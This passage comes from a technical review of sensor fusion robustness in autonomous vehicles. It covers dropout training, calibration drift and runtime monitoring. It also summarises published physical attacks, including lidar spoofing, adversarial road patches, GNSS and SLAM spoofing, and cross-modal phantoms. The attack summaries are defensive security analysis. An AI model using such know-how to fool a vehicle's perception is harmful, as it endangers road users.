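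Zhou and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the way such detectors use radar. The camera network usually proposes the objects, and the software then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter throws out ghost points, which is why false radar data do so little harm. It also throws out true radar echoes from a pedestrian whom the camera network missed. One mechanism thus makes the detector resistant to bad radar and unable to benefit from good radar when the camera fails. (They propose weighting each sensor by its estimated reliability, but have not tested the idea.)

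The study simulated all the damage in software, one modality at a time. The radar in nuScenes is sparse, and a denser radar might contribute more. The study includes no early-fusion model because none with public code was found. The one model it classes as late fusion joins the outputs of two encoders, not finished detections, so it is closer to feature-level fusion. The results are good evidence that these camera-radar models depend on the camera, but they do not show that another fusion stage would do better.

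### Training for a missing sensor

The standard remedy for dominance is modality dropout. At each training step, the software takes a recorded scene and, with some probability, blanks out one sensor's features. The network then has to detect every labelled object in the scene from what is left, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to the errors. If the software blanks the camera with probability p_C and the lidar with probability p_L, training minimizes

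(1 − p_C − p_L) · L(both) + p_C · L(lidar only) + p_L · L(camera only)

where L is the detection error with the named inputs. In the simplified model above, a lidar weight of 0.9 and a camera weight of 0.1 would now produce a large third term, so training would raise the weight on the camera.

Narayanan and colleagues use a dropout probability of 0.15. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) go further by showing the network every scene three times: with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. They also changed how BEVFusion joins its features. The original places the camera and lidar arrays side by side, so a missing sensor leaves part of the input empty. Their version averages the two arrays when both are present and passes on the remaining one when a sensor is missing, so the next layer always receives an array of the same shape.

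The table gives mAP on nuScenes for several camera-lidar models after the complete loss of one modality. The MambaFusion figures in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Narayanan and colleagues report.

| Model | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.669 | 0.616 | 0.000 | Thai and colleagues |
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 | Essl and colleagues |
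| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 | Essl and colleagues |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 | Essl and colleagues |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Thai and colleagues |
| MoME | 0.712 | 0.632 | 0.424 | Thai and colleagues |
| MambaFusion | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.504 | Narayanan and colleagues |

Training for missing sensors greatly improves accuracy when a sensor is lost and reduces it little when both work. SB-BEVFusion raised the camera-only score from 0.011 to 0.200 and slightly raised the score with both sensors. Even so, every fusion model in the table scores lower without its cameras than TransFusion-L (0.651), a detector designed for lidar alone. The models differ in their networks and training, so small gaps mean little, but BEVFusion without its cameras is clearly worse than TransFusion-L.

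The results also depend on details beyond the choice of model. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) reports an mAP of 0.003 for CMT on cameras alone, compared with 0.383 in the table. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from different trained weights or a different placeholder for the missing lidar data (*ModalPatch* used zeros). Developers therefore have to test the exact weights and placeholder that the vehicle will use.

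ModalPatch does not change the detector's weights. It stores each sensor's features from the last six frames and, when a sensor's data fail to arrive, uses them to predict the current features. A second network estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is and gives the more uncertain parts less weight. Li and colleagues dropped each sensor's data at random in 30 per cent of frames, so both were missing in about 9 per cent. CMT's mAP fell from 0.701 to 0.429 without ModalPatch and to 0.588 with it.

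This works better for intermittent dropouts, such as those from a loose connector, than for a sensor that has failed completely. If data drop out independently in 30 per cent of frames, the chance that a given sensor is missing for six frames in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 7 in 10,000. But a failed lidar is missing in every frame, so after six frames the memory holds only earlier predictions, and each new prediction builds on those. The memory also cannot contain a pedestrian who stepped out after the lidar failed.

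### When the data are damaged but present

A sensor that delivers wrong data can do more harm than one that delivers none. The clearest example is MoME, the second-best model in the table without lidar. It sends each candidate object to one of three sub-networks, or "experts", which use cameras, lidar or both, and its developers trained it for sensor failures. Its mAP is 0.424 without any lidar, but only 0.108 when Thai and colleagues added simulated crosstalk (false points of the kind that another car's lidar can cause), so it would have performed better with the lidar switched off. BEVFusion, which almost stops working without lidar, still scores 0.673 under crosstalk. Thai and colleagues do not explain MoME's low score, but its training for missing sensors evidently did not prepare it for this kind of false data.

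Expert routing can also take the condition of the data into account. In Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, the process has five steps:

1. Separate encoders turn the camera images and the lidar points into features.
2. A small network summarizes the whole scene. In training, the developers match this summary to a written description of the conditions, so that it captures such things as weather and light.
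3. For each candidate object, the software collects the camera and lidar features around the object's expected position.
4. A router, another small network, combines these local features with the scene summary and outputs three probabilities, one each for the camera, lidar and fusion branches.
5. The branch with the highest probability decodes the object.

This lets the model use, in the same frame, the camera for a distant pedestrian with three lidar points and the lidar for a nearby car in glare. The developers train the three branches first, each with its own detection error, then the scene summary and finally the router. During router training, they degrade or remove one sensor's data and label the correct branch to use, such as the lidar branch when the camera images are bad. This staged method gave an mAP of 0.711, compared with 0.657 for training everything at once.

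Routing adds almost nothing in clear conditions, where a single fusion branch scored 0.707 and the full system 0.711. Three branches without a router scored 0.524, so extra branches lower the score unless something coordinates their outputs. The benefit of routing appears in bad weather. In simulated fog, Zhao and colleagues report 0.692, compared with 0.614 for CMT, the best other model in their comparison. They did not include RoboFusion, which according to Thai and colleagues scores 0.670 in fog and 0.671 in snow, where it beats SARFusion's 0.648.

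If a system chooses a single branch, one wrong choice discards everything the other branches found. Ding and colleagues instead add up the outputs of all three experts, using weights that sum to 1. They also train one encoder to extract what camera and lidar have in common, such as an object's position and size, so that either sensor can supply it. They trained the model only on undamaged data, which makes the test harder and more realistic because no developer can foresee every kind of damage. With heavy fog in both sensors, the model scored 0.639 and BEVFusion scored 0.589. With snow in both, the scores were closer, at 0.584 and 0.564. With only one of 32 lidar beams remaining, the model scored 0.228, about twice BEVFusion's 0.113 but still well below what a camera-only detector achieves.

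A cheaper option is to repair the damaged features and leave the detector as it is. Thai and colleagues insert small correction networks at the points where a finished detector reads its camera and lidar features. Each one computes

F′ = F + γ · R(F)

where F is the original feature array, R is the learned correction and γ is a scale that starts at zero. At first the detector therefore behaves exactly as before, and training changes only the correction networks. On KITTI-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged driving data, the repairs raised one detector's average precision for cars from 0.346 to 0.547 in snow and from 0.451 to 0.603 in fog. Performance on clean data barely changed, and the repairs added 3.5 milliseconds of computing time. Some of this gain may come from training on similar simulated damage.

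The same method raised MoME's average score on nuScenes across six kinds of sensor failure only from 0.570 to 0.575. With no lidar data at all, the method lowered the score slightly, from 0.424 to 0.421. A correction network cannot recreate missing sensor data, though it can clean up weak signals. A developer would also have to validate the repaired system again, because its outputs change even though the original weights do not.

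### Errors in position and time

Fusion can also fail when every sensor delivers good data, if the software assigns the wrong position or time to the data. A timing difference Δt displaces an object by v · Δt, where v is its relative speed, so timing errors are worst for fast traffic. If the lidar's data are 50 milliseconds older than the camera's and an oncoming vehicle approaches at 20 m/s, its positions in the two sensors' data differ by 1 metre. A calibration error of angle θ displaces an object at distance d by d · tan θ, so calibration errors are worst for distant objects. An error of half a degree shifts an object at 50 metres by 0.44 metres.

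The same half-degree error has a different effect at each fusion stage. In a camera image that is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, the error is about 10 pixels, and a pedestrian at 50 metres is only about 14 pixels wide. In early fusion, most of the pedestrian's lidar points would get the colour of the background. If camera and lidar features are instead combined on a grid with half-metre cells, they would end up almost one cell apart, which a network can learn to tolerate.

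Late fusion is also vulnerable to misalignment. Suppose two sensors' boxes for the same object are offset sideways by about 0.44 metres, and the merging rule requires the overlap to be at least half of the total area they cover. The boxes for a car 1.8 metres wide overlap by 61 per cent and are merged. Those for a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide overlap by only 15 per cent, so the vehicle counts one person as two. Matching small objects by the distance between the boxes' centres avoids this, but it can merge two people walking side by side.

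MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that adds simulated damage to nuScenes at three levels of severity, includes both spatial and temporal misalignment. Essl and colleagues report results as the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. BEVFusion's score fell from 0.703 to 0.584, 0.494 and 0.424 as spatial misalignment increased, and to 0.628, 0.539 and 0.468 as temporal misalignment increased. Their own model, trained with sensor dropout to handle missing sensors, did only slightly better at the highest severity, scoring 0.441 with spatial misalignment and 0.471 with temporal. This is unsurprising because dropout teaches a network to work with one sensor, not to handle conflicting data from two.

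Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which heat, vibration and stress on the mountings caused calibration to drift by 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles on the road. They changed the cameras' assumed angles and positions and measured the effect on an early version of their model. An error of 0.5 degrees and 5 centimetres lowered its NDS from 0.732 to 0.708, and twice that error lowered it to 0.679. They then added a small network that compares the camera and lidar features, estimates the offset between them and shifts both to match. The scores rose to 0.748 with no error, 0.734 with the smaller error and 0.716 with the larger one.

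The loss of 0.024 is an average over all objects, so it understates the effect on distant ones. At 10 metres, an error of half a degree shifts an object's position by only 9 centimetres. The nuScenes scoring is also lenient. It accepts a detection whose centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, and averages the results over limits from 0.5 to 4 metres. A detection shifted by 0.44 metres can pass every limit and still place a cyclist in the wrong lane.

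Automatic alignment can also hide a sensor bracket that is slowly working loose, because the network compensates and detection stays good until the error exceeds what it can correct. The vehicle should therefore record the estimated offset so that a mechanic can find the loose bracket before that happens.

One timing problem can distort lidar data before fusion begins. A lidar collects its points while the vehicle is moving, and software shifts them to where they would have been at a single moment. If the estimate of the vehicle's motion is wrong, the points smear. In tests of this error that Narayanan and colleagues compile, BEVFusion fell from an mAP of 0.685 to 0.276 and TransFusion from 0.664 to 0.090. Both drops were far larger than those caused by simulated snow, rain or fog. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell from 0.593 to 0.110, so the fault is in the lidar data and no choice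 of fusion stage prevents it. A camera detector that needs no lidar points would have kept working.

### Is late fusion more robust?

Engineers often recommend late fusion for robustness because it prevents a damaged sensor from corrupting the other sensor's detector. But a damaged sensor can still add false objects to the merged result or, if the merging rule keeps only objects that both sensors detect, remove real ones.

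An older experiment also counts against the advice as a general rule. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked camera-lidar detectors that combined their data early or late. Early fusion withstood the attacks better at first, but the two did about equally well once the researchers trained both on attacked examples. One possible explanation is that a network with access to both inputs can learn which combinations are implausible, such as the image of a car with no lidar points on it. The experiment predates most of the grid-based models in use today, so its results may not carry over to them.

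The case for late fusion is much stronger when a sensor is missing or its data are useless. The surviving detector then performs as well as it would alone, whereas a feature-level model may perform far worse. A hybrid design can have the advantages of both by using feature-level fusion for normal driving and running a camera-only and a lidar-only detector beside it. SARFusion comes close, because each of its three branches learns to detect objects independently. But its router sends each object to only one branch, so the other two produce no result for it. A hybrid designed for safety would run all three branches on the whole scene and keep three separate lists of detected objects.

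If a pedestrian appears in the lidar detector's list but not in the fused list, the vehicle can be cautious about that specific object, and engineers know where to look for the error. If the lidar fails, the camera detector's list is available immediately. The extra detectors need computing time, although they can share encoders with the fused model. With shared encoders, however, a fault in the camera encoder damages both the fused list and the camera list, leaving only the lidar list intact.

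The hybrid also needs a rule for combining the lists, and the drop to 0.524 in SARFusion's test without a router shows how much a poor combination can reduce performance. One cautious rule would be to use the fused list by default and add an object from a single-sensor list only if the object is close, in the vehicle's path and present for several frames. This would limit ghosts while still catching many of the missed objects that could cause a crash.

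Developers can check whether they need such a design by removing each sensor's data in turn from recorded drives and comparing the fused model with a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. They should repeat the comparison with damaged data, since MoME passes the first test for lidar but fails the second. Wherever the fused model scores lower, a separate detector would give the vehicle a better fallback.

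## How do attacks on sensors get past fusion?

A voting rule that works against random failures may fail against an attacker. The table shows how the three voting rules perform when an attacker fully controls one or two of three independent channels. As before, each channel that the attacker does not control misses 1 real object in 1,000 and, on an empty road, reports a false object in 1 second out of 1,000.

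| The vehicle accepts an object if | Real object missed, one channel attacked | Real object missed, two attacked | Ghost accepted, one channel attacked | Ghost accepted, two attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any channel reports it | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | always | always |
| at least two report it | 2 in 1,000 | always | 2 in 1,000 | always |
| all three report it | always | always | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

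Under two-of-three voting, an attacker who controls one channel nearly always fails to hide an object or fake one. Each of the other rules protects well against one of these attacks but not at all against the other.

These figures require separate channels, and a feature-level model provides only one. Attackers can get past such a model in three ways: by corrupting the sensor that dominates the fused result, by corrupting a minor sensor whose data the network still mixes into everything, or by making several sensors produce consistent but false data.

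### Deceiving the dominant sensor

Most camera-lidar models rely mainly on the lidar, so deceiving the lidar is often enough to fool them. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) tested this on recorded drives and in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Fusion weakened attacks on the camera, but attackers with only limited access to the lidar data could still cause emergency braking or collisions.

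A working camera doesn't always reveal false lidar points. All points along one line of sight land on the same pixel, so the part of the image that shows a car 30 metres ahead corresponds to a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that starts at the lens and widens with distance. If an attacker adds false lidar points inside this frustum at 25 metres, the camera and the lidar both indicate a car in that direction. Their readings can differ only in the car's distance, and its apparent size is a weak clue to that. A car at 25 metres looks 1.2 times as wide as the same car at 30 metres, but real cars and vans differ in size by about that much.

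Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this frustum attack, which alters only lidar data, succeeded against three perception designs that used lidar alone and three that fused it with cameras. The attacker did not need to know the networks' internals, and three specialized defences failed to detect the attack.

### Deceiving a sensor that the network hardly uses

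An attack can get past fusion through the sensor that a detector relies on less. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, a camera-lidar detector, by altering only the images. They made it miss 94 per cent of the vehicles it had previously detected, and they created false vehicles in 89 per cent of attempts. They then measured its reliance on each sensor by pairing the images from 600 scenes with lidar data from other scenes. AVOD still correctly located 91 per cent of the objects in the lidar data, so it relied more on lidar than on the images.

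The simplified model from the previous section shows how this can happen. It scores an object as 0.9 times the lidar evidence plus 0.1 times the camera evidence and reports anything above 0.5. If both kinds of evidence range from 0 to 1, the camera can never cancel a strong lidar detection. But the features inside a neural network often have no such limits. If an altered image pushes the camera value to −5, the score is

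0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

and the model misses an object that the lidar detected perfectly. More generally, a change Δ in an image feature shifts every fused feature that uses it by wΔ, where w is the weight of the connection. A small weight helps only if Δ cannot grow to make up for it.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to six newer camera-lidar models, using a printed pattern, or patch, that leaves the lidar data untouched. They first put the patch on the road in front of a stationary car, in a recorded nuScenes scene at a traffic light. The accuracy (mAP) of two versions of BEVFusion fell sharply, from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. The accuracy of the other four models barely changed.

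The patch reduced detection performance much more than having no cameras would. The worse-affected version of BEVFusion scores 0.679 on nuScenes with both sensors and 0.649 when trained on lidar alone, a drop of about 4 per cent, while the patch caused a drop of 57 per cent. The two drops were measured on different scenes, but the gap is so large that a vehicle facing this attack would almost certainly do better with its cameras switched off and using a lidar-only detector.

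When Cheng and colleagues put the patch on a vehicle instead, all six models were vulnerable. The average confidence for that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the reporting threshold of 0.3, while detection of other objects hardly changed.

The attack on the road works only at short range. In a separate test with a larger patch, it cut mAP by 71 per cent at 8.5 metres, by 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake, so it should have detected a pedestrian and started braking before the patch has any effect. The danger is greater for a vehicle waiting to pull away at a junction. A patch on another vehicle works at longer range, and in simulation a large one still worked at 15 metres.

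### Making the sensors agree

An attacker can deceive a camera and a lidar together with one physical object, because the object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Such an object is a deliberately designed common cause, in the sense used earlier. This weakens the usual security argument for fusion, which is that an attacker is unlikely to deceive every sensor at once. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues used a specially shaped object to mislead both sensors, so that the vehicle failed to detect the object.

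Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended the approach to camera, lidar and radar together. In tests on a Lincoln MKZ research car with all three sensors, two small objects continuously hid a vehicle ahead. They counted the vehicle as detected if any single sensor found it, so even the most cautious voting rule, which accepts a report from any channel, would not have helped.

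An attacker can also try to make the sensors agree on an object that isn't there. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by copying cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes from the KITTI dataset. They inserted each phantom into both the image and the lidar points, at matching positions 20 to 40 metres ahead. The perception system reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians.

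This is weaker evidence against fusion than it first appears. The phantoms were copies of real objects, so a detector that reported them was responding correctly to its data. The 85.5 per cent may mostly reflect how often the system finds cars and pedestrians in general. Khan and Hasan used a system built on PointPillars, a network designed for lidar points, and did not test phantoms in only one sensor, so we can't tell how much the agreement between sensors contributed. The simulation also assumes that the attacker can already do the hard part, which is producing two convincing false signals at the same place and time while the vehicle is moving. It does illustrate that fusion cannot reject a false object if the data from every sensor support it.

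### Moving the vehicle on its own map

An attack on localization leaves the surrounding objects alone and changes where the vehicle places itself. Localization software usually weights each source by its accuracy. If σ_L is the typical error of the position from lidar and a map, and σ_G is the typical error of the satellite position, the weight of the satellite position is

w = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_G²)

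With σ_L = 0.1 metres and σ_G = 1 metre, w is about 0.01, so a false satellite position 5 metres to the side would move the estimate by only 5 centimetres. A filter would probably discard the false position anyway, using the same test that a tracker uses to match detections. Here m² is 5² ÷ (0.1² + 1²), or about 25, far above the limit of 9.21.

Now suppose the vehicle enters a stretch of road with few landmarks, where σ_L rises to 2 metres. The satellite weight rises to 0.8, and the same false position moves the estimate by 4 metres, more than a typical lane width. The false position also passes the filter, because m² is now 5² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 5. When one source becomes less certain, the software rightly relies more on the others, so an attacker who falsifies one of those can move the estimate further.

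Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues that exploits such moments to override the more reliable inputs and send a vehicle off the road. The attack must last long enough for the error to build up, and false satellite signals usually give the attacker only metre-level control. Zhang and colleagues add that combining satellite positions with inertial, lidar and camera data normally reduces the effect of these signals.

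Attackers can also target the position that a vehicle estimates from lidar. In trials on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three of the popular lidar localization algorithms it tested. Earlier attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, but the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) works there too. The same paper reports that comparing the lidar position with the inertial estimate revealed the attack and limited the drift.

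Inertial sensors are a good reference only for a short time. With the accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, the inertial position estimate is off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds. The estimate can reveal a sudden jump of 4 metres, but a false position that drifts slowly may look like ordinary sensor error.

Even a small error in a car's estimated position can affect other parts of its software. In an experiment on recorded data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimated position by less than a metre. In the case they present, the prediction module then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

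### Which errors reach the brakes

An attack has to do more than fool a detector to cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences and traced how each attack's error would pass from the sensor to the brakes. Two experts analyzed each attack separately, then agreed on a single analysis. Fifteen other researchers checked analyses of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated each aspect of the analyses as correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how the method handles uncertainty.

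Three properties largely determine whether an error causes a collision or hard braking. The error must persist from frame to frame (continuity), and its effect must come close to the vehicle (distance). The third property is precision, or how closely the error matches what the attacker intended. Weather, lighting and the attacker's ignorance of the vehicle's software all reduce precision.

Sustained success matters more for hiding an object than for faking one. Suppose an attack has an independent 70 per cent chance of working in each frame, and the tracker needs three detections in five frames to confirm an object. The attacker has an 84 per cent chance of getting a fake object confirmed within half a second. To hide a pedestrian for two seconds, the attacker must prevent confirmation throughout, and the chance of doing so is at most 49 per cent.

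The main example that Zhang and colleagues work through is a false vehicle in the lidar data. The obvious approach is to make it appear directly ahead, so that the car has to brake at once. But a real object less than 5 metres away returns a dense set of points, which is hard to imitate on a modern lidar. An attacker could instead create a false vehicle farther away that seems to be moving towards the car's path. The process would have four steps:

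1. The false points appear over several frames, and the detector reports a moving vehicle.
2. The tracker confirms it and estimates its speed.
3. The prediction module extends its path until it crosses the car's.
4. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

In this version the attacker doesn't have to fake a nearby object, because the prediction module turns a distant false object into an immediate conflict. The false object still has to get through fusion, and the example assumes that fusion gives lidar more weight than the camera. Zhang and colleagues think existing methods can achieve the necessary continuity, but this is their judgment, not a road-test result.

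Small errors can also have large effects. In another experiment on recorded data, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker treat it as a new object and delete the car's track, so the car temporarily had no predicted path. With the lidar data delayed by a second, BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

Other parts of the software can stop an attack that fools the detector. Apollo smooths each object's observed path before predicting where it will go, and makes no prediction for objects that are barely moving. According to Zhang and colleagues, this would defeat a published attack that makes a parked car seem about to drive off.

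Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that only 4 had been tested against sensor fusion. We therefore learn little from the success rates of the other 55 about how they would work on a vehicle with several sensors. Many would probably fail, because a camera may still detect an object that has vanished from the lidar data. But so few tests are also a poor basis for trusting fusion, especially since attackers who planned for it have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder but does not guarantee that they will fail.

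### How realistic the attacks are

Most of the evidence comes from altered recordings. In the survey of 48 studies mentioned earlier, Khan, Islam and Hasan found that most of the work targets one sensor at a time, and they list limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

The most realistic tests of lidar attacks come from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Earlier physical tests used stationary targets or vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. Sato and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at a lidar on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. The car was not driving itself. With one current lidar, the attack hid a pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

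The results were less clear for a newer lidar that marks its own pulses to recognize them. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time at 30 to 40 metres and 50 per cent at 20 to 30 metres. But the detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres without an attack, so the 50 per cent figure is not evidence that the attack had an effect there.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving test vehicle that ran the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another test, a ghost wall made the vehicle brake to a stop from 15 km/h. Because the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, neither test shows whether a camera would have prevented the error.

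| Work | Target | What the researchers tested | Did the test include fusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Camera | Altered recordings | Yes, one model |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera | Altered recordings, simulation, and new photographs combined with recorded lidar data | Yes, six models |
| Khan and Hasan | Camera and lidar | Altered recordings | Yes, but with no single-sensor comparison |
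| Zhu and colleagues | Camera, lidar and radar | Physical objects and a research car | They counted a detection by any sensor |
| *SLAMSpoof* | Lidar localization | Real ground vehicles | No |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar detection | A car at up to 60 km/h and a self-driving vehicle at up to 15 km/h | No |

None of these tests involved attacking a complete vehicle that uses fusion while it drove itself at normal speed. Cheng and colleagues ran a partly physical test. They printed the road patch, photographed three people near it, and inserted the photographs into a recorded drive. The average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, so the patch still works after being printed and photographed. However, the attack requires complete knowledge of the model.

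Sato and colleagues could fake objects only on an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats that method but does not prevent the attack that hides real ones. Mirrors may avoid the timing defence because they return the lidar's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors on real roads or test grounds only at low speed, in dry weather and with one family of spinning lidars, so the mirrors' effect at motorway speed is unknown.

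The best evidence on production systems concerns traffic signs. According to a summary on daily.dev, researchers tried published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but the results did not generalize to others.

No one has been publicly confirmed to have used a sensor attack to harm an autonomous vehicle on a public road, but an operator might not recognize an attack. If a vehicle brakes for no visible reason or loses part of its lidar data for two seconds, a fault or bad weather is the more obvious explanation.

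### Design choices that changed the outcome

Cheng and colleagues traced the difference between the BEVFusion models and the others to the networks that process the images. BEVFusion uses a Swin Transformer, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other, so a pattern on the road can affect the features of a pedestrian several metres away. At least three of the four models that withstood the road patch use ResNet, which computes features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one version of BEVFusion with ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They did not repeat the road attack on the retrained model, and ResNet did not protect the other models from a patch on the target.

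A design that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. The patch on the road did not affect TransFusion, but TransFusion detects nothing without lidar, so an attacker who can remove an object's lidar points has little need to deceive the cameras.

Late fusion can have the same weakness if its merging rule favours one sensor. Attacks on lidar alone have succeeded against Apollo, which merges finished detections. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because Apollo gives the lidar results more weight.

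Training helps only partly. Park and colleagues retrained AVOD in several ways and attacked it again:

| Version of AVOD | Attacks that hid a vehicle | Attacks that created a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| Trained on simulated fog, snow and other distortions | 92% | 85% |
| Trained to tolerate noise in one sensor, with a special fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Trained on attacked examples | 63% | 51% |

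Training on bad-weather examples made almost no difference, which fits the earlier distinction between performance limitations and attacks. Training on attacked examples protected best against attacks that hide objects, but both this training and the special fusion layer lowered accuracy on normal data.

According to the daily.dev summary, memory in commercial sign-recognition systems is a key factor in whether attacks succeed. If a system remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame. An attack that works in 95 per cent of frames, with each frame independent of the others, has only a 21 per cent chance of hiding a sign for 30 frames (0.95³⁰). The same memory would help an attacker who wants to fake a sign, since one successful frame may be enough.

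Designers could also limit how far any one sensor can move the fused result. In the simplified model, restricting the camera evidence to between 0 and 1 would stop an altered image from cancelling a strong lidar detection. But the camera would then add at most 0.1 to the score, too little to restore a pedestrian whom an attacker had removed from the lidar data. If the camera had enough influence to do that, a false image could make the vehicle detect an object that isn't there. Changing the weights alone cannot solve this problem, because the vehicle also needs some way to judge which sensor is wrong.

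## How can the vehicle tell that its perception is unreliable?

A vehicle on the road has no list of true objects to check its detections against. Its runtime monitor, the component that assesses whether perception is trustworthy while the vehicle drives, therefore has to use indirect evidence. It can check the condition of the sensors, the behaviour of the neural network, the consistency of detections with earlier frames and the laws of motion, or the agreement between modalities. Each check can catch some of the failures that cause the vehicle to miss the pedestrian at dusk.

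### Checking the sensors

The simplest monitors test whether new data arrive on time. A camera that has sent nothing for 300 milliseconds, or the same image three times, clearly has a fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also covers robots, notes that such health checks cannot detect errors of meaning, so a robot that grasps the wrong cup may trigger no alarm. Similarly, a working camera can deliver every frame on time while the detector misses the pedestrian in all of them.

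The vehicle must check the sensor data to detect dirt, blockage and glare. Mud on a camera lens stays in one place in the image while the scene moves, so software can look for areas that barely change over several seconds of driving. Fog and condensation lower the contrast, and direct sun pushes pixels to their maximum value. A dirty lidar cover reduces the number of points returned from the road surface.

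These checks work better for large obstructions than for small ones. At 40 metres, an adult pedestrian fills about 1 by 2.5 degrees of the view, which is less than a thousandth of an image that covers 70 by 40 degrees. A smear just big enough to hide the pedestrian therefore hardly changes the image's average sharpness. Scoring small regions separately would help, but a clear sky or a smooth road also has little contrast, and every extra region is another source of false alarms.

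Some of the best measurements of self-diagnosis in production cars concern lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding et al., 2026) studied the dashboard symbol that tells drivers whether lane-keeping assistance detects the lane, using 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. Nobody had recorded when the markings were truly hard to see, so the study relied on three imperfect clues: the dashboard status, the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same road, and the driver's steering. A statistical model then used the pattern of agreement among the clues to estimate how often each was right.

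By this estimate, the dashboard reported "not detected" in only 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to see, while the separate system's confidence dropped in 80 per cent. In half of the longer episodes of low confidence, the dashboard status never changed. When the status did not change despite the low confidence and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed.

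The model treats errors in the three clues as independent. Two cameras facing the same low sun may err together, in which case 47 per cent is probably too generous. On the other hand, in some of the silent episodes the car's own camera may have seen the lane well while only the separate system struggled. The status is also a message to the driver, so a manufacturer may know more than it displays. Yang and colleagues found large differences between makes, which they take as a sign that more complete reporting is possible.

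### Measuring the model's uncertainty

A detector gives a confidence score to each object it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether low confidence indicates that the lidar detector CenterPoint has missed something in the frame. It did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and the highest confidence in a crowded frame is usually high.

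The vehicle can also run several networks, or several variants of one, and measure how much their answers spread. If five networks give the pedestrian scores of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, the mean is 0.6. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 have the same mean, but the result then depends heavily on which network the vehicle uses. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) measured this spread for stop signs. In heavy rain, with another vehicle partly hiding the sign, the spread was exceptionally wide and the detection came dangerously late. The method fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer, which is common if they were trained on the same data.

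A monitor can also check whether the input resembles the training data. For each frame, it records the detector's internal features and measures their distance from those of familiar frames. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar scene, such as a person lying in the road. But unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, and many misses occur in familiar ones, for instance when a parked car hides most of a pedestrian.

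TRIM goes a step further and learns what the features look like when the detector misses something. It leaves CenterPoint unchanged and works in four steps:

1. At chosen layers of the detector, software reads out every channel, a grid of values that responds to one learned pattern.
2. It reduces each channel to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
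3. It collects these numbers over four frames, which in this dataset span 1.5 seconds.
4. A small network turns the sequence into a probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide.

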